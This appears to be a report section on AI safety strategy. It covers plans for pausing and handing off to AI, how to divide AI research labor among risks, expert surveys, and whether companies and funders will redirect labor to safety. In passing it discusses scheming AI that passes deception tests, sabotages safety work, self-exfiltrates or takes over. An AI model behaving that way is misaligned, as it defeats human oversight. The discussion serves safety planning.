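In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) sorted strategies by how much political will they require. Plan A relies on international cooperation to provide about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, a safety team does what it can inside a company that keeps building stronger models. Greenblatt estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under a fifth plan, E, which assumes the least political will. After considering how likely each situation was, he advised people to concentrate on C and D.

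Greenblatt and Larsen's draft roadmap works out Plan C for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. AI Futures Project lists it among the speculative supplements to *AI 2040*, whose proposal to governments is a version of Plan A. Greenblatt and Larsen call the draft very rough. They think a misaligned takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows it, because the company would have so little time. The plan has four phases:

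1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the labor in AI research about three times as productive.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** comes next. AI is now very useful for safety work but also capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern. "Elicitation" means getting a model to do work as good as it is capable of.
3. **The pause** begins when AI could automate both AI research and safety research. The company stops making its models more capable in general and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy and good at safety work.
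4. **After the handoff**, AI systems manage further development, including the alignment of their successors.

They pause late because stronger agents do more safety work per month. By Greenblatt's 0.6 estimate, a six-month pause would yield about 12 months' worth of human-speed safety research at the stage when AI makes capabilities research labor three times as productive, and about 30 months' worth at the 15-fold stage. The argument assumes that the company can get safely from the first stage to the second. If it can't keep the stronger agents under control, it should pause earlier and accept less help.

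In the first two phases, safety effort goes into building and studying models that resemble scheming ones, getting agents to do better work on hard conceptual questions, doing interpretability and other basic science, and keeping possibly disloyal agents from doing harm. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that half the value of studying scheming-like models comes from those in which scheming arises fairly naturally, a third from looser analogies, and a sixth from models that researchers directly train to scheme.

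Some of the labor should go toward gaining time. Agents could build tools for verifying international agreements, help governments slow the spread of dangerous models, and produce demonstrations that make officials more willing to act. Greenblatt and Larsen also list weapons research that might extend a country's lead, which they admit is dangerous, partly because a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons. The verification tools seem a much better choice because they are easier to test and would still be useful if the company's lead turned out to be shorter than expected.

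Biodefense and cyber defense get less labor than they would under Plan A or B. With such a short lead, the company will soon have to hand control to AI far more capable than humans, which leaves little time for those defenses to be useful. Pandemic defenses would also take longer to build than the lead lasts. Greenblatt and Larsen would have agents do only the easiest of this work. If governments had secured several years, people would live alongside powerful AI for much longer before any handoff, and better defenses would protect them throughout.

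This division makes sense for a company that expects misalignment first and has months to prepare, but it is a poor guide for a government or foundation that can start years earlier and must also worry about human attackers. A company that follows it should want someone else to build the masks and patch the power grid.

The handoff is harder to defend than the rest of the plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to plans that end with AI in charge, but thinks the proposed alternatives are either worse or unstable. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Greenblatt and Larsen would reply that under Plan C the company can't make that choice for everyone, because a less careful rival is only months behind.

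### Whether people need a breakthrough first

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, reject relying on AI for alignment research. As Carlsmith understands their view, AI labor will remain unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, which ordinary human researchers can't do. People would first have to enhance human intelligence, for example by whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). That would probably take a long time, so it would require a sustained global pause.

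In MIRI's statement *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's technical understanding, and they call for an aggressive policy response. On this view, the agents' success with measured behaviors is irrelevant, because a model can learn to pass every test for deception and still have goals that nobody has measured.

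Carlsmith replies that giving up on AI labor now would discard the most powerful and most dangerous tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it well. Long pauses are hard to achieve, so he places a heavy burden of proof on strategies that depend entirely on them. He supports careful work on human enhancement but worries that it will take too long. Carlsmith published both essays before announcing, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), that he was moving to a company whose safety plans depend on AI labor.

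Carlsmith is right that nobody has shown automated alignment research to be hopeless, but attempting it could still do harm, wherever the burden of proof lies. He himself says it could speed up capabilities, distract from restraint or make people complacent. A company with thousands of agents producing alignment papers may find it easier to persuade itself that the next model is safe.

Greenblatt guesses, with great uncertainty, that whole brain emulation would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI exists, with huge amounts of AI labor and perhaps trillions of dollars. That might fit within Plan A's ten years, but it is almost hopeless with a lead of 12 months or less. Even the route that MIRI's leaders prefer may therefore need AI labor, though for neuroscience rather than alignment. A company with a short lead can't take that route, so it has to use AI for alignment research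 or stop.

Better evidence about whether AI agents can do conceptual research would help decide between these views. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest testing whether agents can rediscover unpublished theoretical work, including work from MIRI. If the agents repeatedly failed, the case for a long pause would be much stronger. Success would show that they can do this research, but a scheming AI could pass the test and still sabotage its later work.

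Some uses of AI labor make sense on either view. Agents can look for clear evidence that models are misaligned, which Carlsmith considers valuable even if they never solve alignment. Governments would need such evidence to justify a pause, and agents can also build the tools to verify that pause. A planner who finds MIRI's leaders persuasive should shift labor toward these tasks and away from methods for making the next model look safer.

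## Dividing the labor when the first risk is uncertain

A planner who can't tell which risk will come first should usually divide AI research labor among several kinds of protective work, with a large share going to work that would help no matter which risk comes first. Putting all the labor on the risk most likely to come first can be the worst choice, even when the planner is right about which risk that is.

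### How far informed people disagree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own, but they still disagreed widely. Asked which three of 24 risks worried them most over the next five years, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose power centralization. Even the top choice was only about twice as common as the 12.5% expected from random picking.

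The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. The averages were 21% for weapons and cyberattacks (roughly misuse), 18% for power centralization (roughly structural disruption) and about 17% for misalignment. These gaps are too small to support a ranking, since the 95% confidence intervals for the first two overlap, at 15.1% to 27.5% and 12.1% to 24.8%. Each expert also rated only the risks they were familiar with, so each average comes from a different set of people.

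Different groups emphasize different AI risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, but a third also expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, no topic dominated when AI researchers named their single greatest worry. Malicious use was the top worry for 11%, jobs for 7% and a threat to human existence for 3%.

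Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Respondents most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. An event of that size probably wouldn't end the window. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The same experts gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040.

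These numbers are hard to reconcile. The forecasters' answers imply a chance of about 15% by 2031 for any event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing something generally much worse by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. The probabilities therefore deserve less trust than the rankings, but even the rankings come from a slightly different question, because nobody asked which risk would end the window first. Misuse looks most likely to come first, but putting that chance at 90% would be hard to defend.

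### Three policies and an invented example

A planner who is unsure which risk will come first could prioritize the most likely one, weigh each kind of work by the probabilities and by how much risk it removes, or favor work that is useful under several possible orderings of the risks. To compare these policies, suppose that only misuse or misalignment could come first, and that the planner puts the chance that misuse comes first at 60%. The table gives invented figures for the points of risk that one unit of labor removes.

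| Kind of work | If misuse comes first | If misalignment comes first | Average at a 60% chance of misuse first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defense | 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Lab security | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alignment research | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |

Lab security has the highest average, although it is not the best work in either case. It helps in both because thieves could use stolen weights for attacks, and some of the barriers that prevent theft would also stop a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company. A planner who chooses the best work for the most likely first risk would pick cyber defense, which has the lowest average of the three.

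If p is the chance that misuse comes first, the averages are

Cyber defense = 0.5 + 2.5p

Lab security = 2.5

Alignment research = 4 − 3p

The labor should go to alignment research if p is below 50%, to lab security if p is between 50% and 80%, and to cyber defense if p is above 80%. So two planners who put p at 55% and 75% should both choose lab security, even though they disagree strongly about the order of the risks.

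Weighing the work by probability and favoring work that is useful under several orders give the same answer here, but they can give different answers. If lab security removed only 2 points in each case, it would still be the most even-handed work of the three, but at every value of p, cyber defense or alignment research would be the better choice. With the other figures unchanged, lab security has to remove more than about 2.1 points to be the best choice at some value of p. Usefulness under several orders is a good reason to consider a measure, but the planner still has to estimate how much risk it would remove.

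### Diminishing returns

With constant returns, the best plan is to spend all the labor on one kind of work. In practice, returns fall because agents find the easy flaws and run the most informative experiments first. Suppose the chance of misuse coming first is still 60%, the planner has 10 units of labor, and each further unit spent on the same work removes 10% less risk than the one before it.

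| Division of 10 units | Points removed with constant returns | Points removed with falling returns |
|---|---|---|
| All on cyber defense | 20.0 | 13.0 |
| All on lab security | 25.0 | 16.3 |
| 6 on cyber defense, 4 on alignment research | 20.8 | 16.9 |
| 5 on lab security, 3 on alignment research, 2 on cyber defense | 23.1 | 20.0 |

The last row shows the best division when returns fall. The planner finds it by assigning labor one unit at a time to whichever work would remove the most risk. After two units on lab security, a third would remove 2.03 points, while a first unit of alignment research would remove 2.2. The row above divides the labor in proportion to the probabilities and ignores returns. That is much better than working only on the most likely risk, but it misses the chance to do work that helps in both cases.

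Spreading the labor also reduces the loss from a wrong guess. If misuse comes first, putting all 10 units on cyber defense removes 19.5 points, compared with 18.6 for the best division. If misalignment comes first, putting all 10 on cyber defense removes 3.3 points, compared with 22 for the division. The probabilities don't have to be very accurate either. If the true chance of misuse coming first is 70%, the same division removes only 0.3 points less than the ideal one. At 30%, it removes about 2 points less, out of 23.

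Returns in each area diminish with everyone's combined labor, so a small organization should look at what others are already doing and doesn't need a balanced portfolio of its own. If other groups have put five units into lab security, the next unit there lowers risk by about 1.5 points, and a newcomer with one unit should give it to alignment research.

Spreading labor across risks fails when each addition to a defense is worth more than the last, as with a border wall. If a defense is useless until it is nearly complete, a planner should either assign enough labor to finish it or assign none.

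### A survey of what research can achieve

Saeri and colleagues can't supply real estimates to replace the invented ones, because they did not ask how easily people could reduce each risk. The closest published attempt at such estimates is *Expert Survey* (2025), in which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

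The researchers rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to measure each area's promise, with a maximum of 25. The table shows the five highest-rated areas and two from lab security.

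| Research area | Importance (number of raters) | Tractability (number of raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
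| Testing for hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.1 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.6 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

The samples are tiny. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree," forecasting would have dropped from first place to sixth. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas from the ranking because too few people had rated them, and they call the results directional. Machine learning academics may also have tilted the ratings toward topics popular in their field. The survey left out governance, so it doesn't cover most work on structural disruption.

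Still, all of the top five are ways of finding out what AI can do or is doing, which helps a planner learn which danger is closest. In the invented example, a planner who knew the order of the risks could always choose the best work for it. At constant returns, each unit of labor would then remove 3.4 points on average instead of 2.5, so it would be worth using up to about a quarter of the labor to learn that order. No test is that good, but the calculation shows why measurement should get a real share of the labor, not just whatever is left over.

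In the example, lab security is the better choice only if a unit of labor achieves enough, and the low tractability scores for lab security suggest it may not. But the respondents were judging what $10 million of mostly human research could do in early 2025. AI labor may now do better on software security than the scores suggest, though not on securing chips and buildings.

### Looking for measures that many views support

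Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, tries to avoid having to settle the order. He looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, on many views of AI, and then picks the most neglected relative to their potential, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. His 2026 list has 11 priorities:

1. Speed up research on alignment and control before AI itself speeds up.
2. Have outsiders test what AI can do, and track computing power.
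3. Agree on red lines and emergency plans, including an off-switch.
4. Work out how an international slowdown would operate.
5. Keep a balance of power while working toward a bargain to share AI's benefits.
6. Secure the laboratories.
7. Remove the worst risks from engineered pandemics.
8. Prepare for questions that come after artificial general intelligence, such as how to treat digital minds.
9. Prepare to use AI for all of this.
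10. Make more people aware of the problem, and train them to work on it.
11. Improve the list.

Lab security shows how the method works. Someone who wants the United States to beat China and someone who wants everyone to slow down both have reason to keep models from being stolen.

A search for agreement may favor familiar or weak measures. In the example, a measure that removed 0.3 points of risk in either case would easily pass Todd's first test. A measure that removed 9 points if misalignment came first but added 1 point if misuse did would fail, even though with a 60% chance that misuse comes first it would remove 3 points on average, more than lab security. People also agree more easily about things they have heard of. AI labor could make this worse. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article on caution in science, describes a study of 41 million research papers that found AI tools favored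 established fields over new ones.

Todd's later steps partly answer this objection. He ranks measures by how neglected they are, which favors less familiar ones, and he includes questions that only tens of people in the world work on. He also includes planning a slowdown, which is controversial. The objection is more serious for his choice of whom to consult, because he looks for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, and they may share blind spots. Agreement is stronger evidence when people support a measure for different reasons, as they do with lab security.

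Todd also admits that every item on the list has drawbacks and could easily make things worse. Because the list covers nearly every kind of protective work in this report, a planner can't use it to decide how many agents to give each one. It is most useful for checking that a portfolio has no obvious gaps.

### What evidence should move labor

In the invented example, only some news should change the plan. A planner who starts with a 60% probability that misuse comes first should move to 75% after seeing a result that is twice as likely if misuse comes first as if it doesn't. Lab security is still best at 75%. A result three times as likely raises the probability to 82%, which is enough to switch to cyber defense. If returns diminish, the planner should move a few units of labor at a time instead of switching everything at a threshold.

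The Forecasting Research Institute has shown how to link test results to risk in advance. It asked experts for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models had shown certain abilities by early 2026. A planner who agreed with those estimates could decide beforehand how much labor to move if models passed tests of those abilities. Deciding early matters because, as Todd observes, people soon get used to abilities that would have alarmed them a couple of years before.

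The triggers should be test results and incidents, because expert opinion can be slow to change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but tests then found that it already had.

For misalignment and weight theft, the most useful signals concern the speed of AI research inside companies. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Cotra wanted companies to report their highest internal test scores every three months, including those of unreleased models. Tests alone would not persuade her, because models reach the top score on each one and researchers then write a harder one. She also wanted to know what share of code changes AI had both written and reviewed, which would show how much authority people had handed over to AI. Faster discovery inside the company would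 be the clearest sign, but a very late one. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research and METR's finding that the pace had doubled are both signals of this kind, and they support giving more labor to alignment and lab security now.

Some public statistics are too slow to help much. Experts told the Forecasting Research Institute that they expect cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 to be $31 billion if AI progress is rapid and $25 billion if it is slow. The gap is small, and the figure comes out only after the year ends. Statistics on jobs and elections have the same problems, so a planner worried about structural disruption will rarely get a clear signal and should do more of the work in advance.

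Labor should also move when it stops achieving much, even if the danger is as close as ever. For example, if maintainers can't absorb any more software fixes, the agents writing them would do more good in another portfolio.

### How quickly labor can move

Agents can change fields far faster than people if the new tasks, test environments and reviewers are ready. Suppose agents lose a week of useful work when they change fields, human researchers lose six months, and the new work is 20% more valuable. The agents make up the loss in five weeks, but the people need two and a half years, which may be longer than the window lasts. People should therefore change fields only for large, lasting gains, while agents can do so on fairly weak evidence.

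Career advice also changes slowly. When a reader asked Todd about the complaint that 80,000 Hours changes its recommendations too often, he replied that the best opportunities change with the situation, and that the organization had been too slow to recommend AI work more strongly after ChatGPT appeared. The complaint and the reply could both be right, since someone halfway through a doctorate can't easily act on better advice.

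This mobility weakens the case for hedging with AI labor. If agents can move as soon as the order of the risks becomes clear, and there is still time for their work to help, the planner can start with the best guess and correct it. But Cotra thinks the time between AI automating AI research and the arrival of systems too powerful to control could be a year or less. A planner who only then starts looking for reviewers, computing power and model access will lose much of that time. Todd wants people to secure the money, computing power and access beforehand, so they can use them at very short notice.

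When planners move agents to a different risk, much of what the agents depend on can't move with them. A virologist who checks vaccine designs can't check a proof about encryption. A company that lets a group use its best model for software may not let it use the same model for biology. Masks, secure buildings and negotiated agreements serve specific purposes, and they take too long to prepare if work starts only once the danger is plain. Planners have to commit to that slow work based on today's probabilities, and choose it partly by how many of the orders in which the risks could arrive it would help with. But they can revise the agents' assignments every few weeks.

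## Who controls the labor and whether they would redirect it

A handful of companies own most AI research labor, and their managers decide every week what it works on. Foundations can buy some of it, and governments can buy it or demand a share by law. None of these groups has incentives that match the order in which the risks are likely to arrive, so even a well-chosen research portfolio may have nobody willing to carry it out.

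### What each of them has reason to fund

A developer gains directly from securing its own weights, because they are its most valuable property. It also gains from alignment research that makes its products reliable enough to sell. Both incentives are limited, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and customers notice a disobedient model much sooner than one with hidden goals.

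Public defenses have few paying customers. Banks buy software security, but no customer pays to lower a whole country's risk of a pandemic. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that companies may prefer to use AI labor for ordinary goods and services because people want to pay for those. She also worried that a company with a big lead might use the labor to seek power for itself. A company that did so would cause structural disruption.

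Companies do support some public defense. The $1 billion that OpenAI committed to defenders in September 2026 also pays for training and technical support, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. OpenAI also offers a biology model to vetted developers and American government partners, as described in May in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Such programs win goodwill, and they cost OpenAI less than their stated value if it values access at list price.

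Governments get the blame when hospitals or power grids fail, so they have good reason to pay for cyber defense and biodefense, and to keep model weights away from rival countries. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against their own abuse of power. They may also be slow to use AI labor. Cotra feared that red tape would leave regulators with much slower tools than the companies they regulate.

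Foundations can pay for work that neither customers nor voters reward. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives this as a reason for the OpenAI Foundation to fund scientific data, which no single institution may have enough incentive to pay for. The same argument applies to pandemic monitoring and alignment theory.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra thinks that if companies' plans to make AI safe with AI labor fail, the most likely reason is that the companies never redirect much of that labor to safety. Once AI is automating AI research, each company will be under tremendous pressure to stay ahead of its competitors. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. That could be more safety workers than it had before, but only 0.1% of its labor, and most of the rest would be making AI stronger.

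Her interviewer had expected her to say that alignment would turn out to be too hard. Cotra thought that was possible but less likely, partly because she was fairly optimistic about getting useful work from early systems that people can't fully trust. If she is right, getting companies to commit labor may matter more than finding better ways to use it.

The figure of 100 workers is illustrative. According to Wiblin, when Cotra gave the interview in October 2025, no leading company had committed to redirecting a particular fraction of its AI labor at the critical time.

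### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

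The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2023, not of its later capacity. If that capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, even the full 20% would have been 8% of the total after one year and 1.3% after three.

This failure supports Cotra's forecast because competition was probably milder then than it would be during an intelligence explosion, although one company's failure doesn't show what every company would do. Outsiders had to rely on a resignation and unnamed sources to learn about it, ten months after the promise.

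### What companies disclose in 2026

Anthropic has published figures showing that 12% of its computing power for AI-run research went to safety in a sample week in July, which is 120 times the share in Cotra's illustration. Her forecast could still come true, since it concerns a later period with stronger AI and more pressure, but Anthropic would have to cut its safety share drastically.

The 12% figure comes from a single week, which may be unusual, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. A planner would also need to know how that labor is divided among the risks, because labor spent entirely on making Claude behave well would do little to protect the power grid.

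OpenAI's 77% rise in contributions to safety and alignment is harder to interpret, because safety's share of its research would still have fallen if the rest had doubled over the same months. The $1 billion for defenders would cover a year of AI use for about 1,670 people if all of it were spent that way and each person used as much as the median OpenAI researcher. That is a lot of help, but we can't tell from the amount whether OpenAI is devoting a large or small part of its labor to public defense.

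### Published shares and rising schedules

Cotra would like to know how each developer divides its human labor, its internal use of AI and its fine-tuning (extra training for particular purposes) between safety and capabilities. She added that the reports would have to be honest and not create perverse incentives. If the public ranked companies by their safety share, for instance, the easiest way to climb the ranking would be to relabel existing work as safety.

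She also wants the safety share to rise on some kind of schedule, because large companies find sudden changes difficult. A company that waited for the critical moment might spend much of a short window debating what to do.

Rapid growth in AI labor makes a schedule easier to keep. Suppose a company has 100 units of AI labor, 12 of them on safety, and its supply grows 25-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold in three months. In those three months it could raise safety's share to 50% without taking any agents off existing work, and its capabilities labor would still grow from 88 units to 112. But a competitor that started with the same labor and kept safety at 12% would have 197 units for capabilities, so the more careful company would fall behind.

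Companies can redirect some of their AI labor without pausing entirely. Cotra describes a range from nearly 100% of AI labor going into stronger AI down to 0%, which would be a pause. Moving part of the way toward 0% delays the danger and adds protective labor.

### Legal minimums and agreements between companies

A law could require the same sacrifice from every company, but it would have to define safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose 6% of a company's labor serves only safety, 24% serves both purposes and 70% serves only capabilities. Its safety share is 6% under a strict definition and 30% under a generous one, which would let it meet a 30% minimum without changing anything. A strict definition would prevent this, but it might discourage mixed projects that do a lot of good.

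Cotra doubted that inspectors could enforce such a law with a checklist. They would have to ask team leaders what their teams were working on and judge the answers, and she thought governments lacked regulators with enough technical depth to do this. Even accurate labels measure only effort, so a company could satisfy the law by assigning its weakest models to safety or choosing the easiest safety projects.

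Narrower requirements would be easier to enforce. An inspector can verify much more easily that a company used a certain amount of computing power to check hospital software than that it did "safety research." This helps governments that expect cyberattacks first, but it is less useful against misalignment, where some of the most important work is hard to define in advance.

Companies could instead agree that each will use half its computing power for safety, so that none loses ground to the others. Cotra expected such a contract to run into serious antitrust problems, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to compete less. Governments could grant an exemption or coordinate the companies directly. An agreement to use the same definitions and publish the results would probably carry less legal risk than one that sets the share of computing power used for safety. However,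 an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind their Chinese competitors, who are only months behind.

### What the White House auditors could check

Outside auditors are about to start work at the leading American AI companies. On September 29, 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named for the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Internal controls monitor models' alignment and capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks the controls, an independent outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

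The companies have since agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An auditor who looks only at controls would not detect the failure Cotra predicts, because a company could have excellent monitoring and still put 0.1% of its labor on safety. The same auditors could probably check allocations too if companies gave them that job and access to the records. Logs track how much computing each project used. Claude has already sorted Anthropic's tasks by how far AI led them, and could also sort them by purpose.

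An auditor could then draw a random sample and have people classify it independently. If the tasks were of similar size and the true safety share was 12%, a sample of 1,000 would usually give a figure within about two percentage points. That is precise enough to catch a company that reported 12% when the true share was 6%, provided everyone used the same definition. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could agree on a definition at those meetings.

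The bigger weakness is that nobody has to act on the auditors' findings. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client.

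Earlier voluntary promises are not encouraging. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, made commitments at the White House that included investing in cybersecurity and insider-threat protection (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023). Two years later, Google DeepMind still planned only the second of RAND's five security levels for some very dangerous models. Promising a specific share of research labor and letting an auditor publish the result would be a much stronger commitment than promising to invest.

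### Foundations that buy AI labor

A foundation with enough money can buy protective labor without waiting for a company to redirect its own. In 2025, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that over 80% of the grant money at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid people's salaries. She thought that most of it might go to AI use or rented chips within a few years, and that the foundation might even hold billions of dollars in reserve and spend them very quickly once AI began automating AI research.

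By then, companies might keep their best models to themselves, or charge a lot for them because the same chips could be training the next model. Cotra expects AI labor to be on sale at first, with the leading companies within about a month of one another and investors wanting revenue. She is much less certain about what happens after that. If each company grows faster as it gets stronger, small leads will widen, and a leader without close competitors could afford to stop selling.

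A foundation can guard against a rise in the price of AI labor by buying chips early and renting them out until it needs them, or by owning shares in companies such as Nvidia. Suppose it has $1 billion and the price of AI labor triples. If it held only cash, it could buy a third as much labor as before. If half the money was in assets that also tripled, it would have $2 billion and could buy two thirds as much. If AI progress stalled, those assets would probably lose value, but the foundation would also need the labor less urgently. It would still need a deal to run the newest models on its own chips. It would also profit from rapid progress that it might have to oppose.

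A donor who has the money may still hesitate to spend it when early signs of an intelligence explosion appear, for fear of wasting $10 billion on a false alarm. Grants at Open Philanthropy usually began with a fairly junior employee and went through two to four layers of approval, which Cotra thought unsuitable for a billion-dollar purchase. She suggested regularly testing how much of grantees' work AI can do, and accounting separately for money spent on AI. The foundation could then raise AI's share of spending gradually, with less need for one enormous decision.

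The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it both controls and partly owns OpenAI, as The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* explains. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, its name for helping society cope with AI's risks. In March, Taylor (2026) said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in these areas and in jobs and community programs.

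The OpenAI Foundation's first resilience priorities were children, biosecurity and model safety. Its essay *Resilience in the age of AI* later added cybersecurity and described technical alignment as essential but only part of what society needs. Zaremba's Japanese version, *AI 時代のレジリエンス*, put the resilience grants then nearing completion at over $130 million.

By comparison, *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba, 2026) announced an initial $250 million for work on the economic effects of AI. The Foundation has also announced $100 million in early life sciences grants and more than $125 million for health data. Resilience makes up a little over a fifth of the combined total, and economic disruption receives the most. These figures don't measure AI labor, since grants can also pay for people, data and equipment.

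The Foundation's control of OpenAI could matter more than its grants. Its board could in principle press OpenAI to assign some of its own agents to biosecurity or cyber defense, including agents that run on models nobody else can buy. But much of the Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value, so the Foundation would also lose money if redirecting that labor let a competitor pull ahead.
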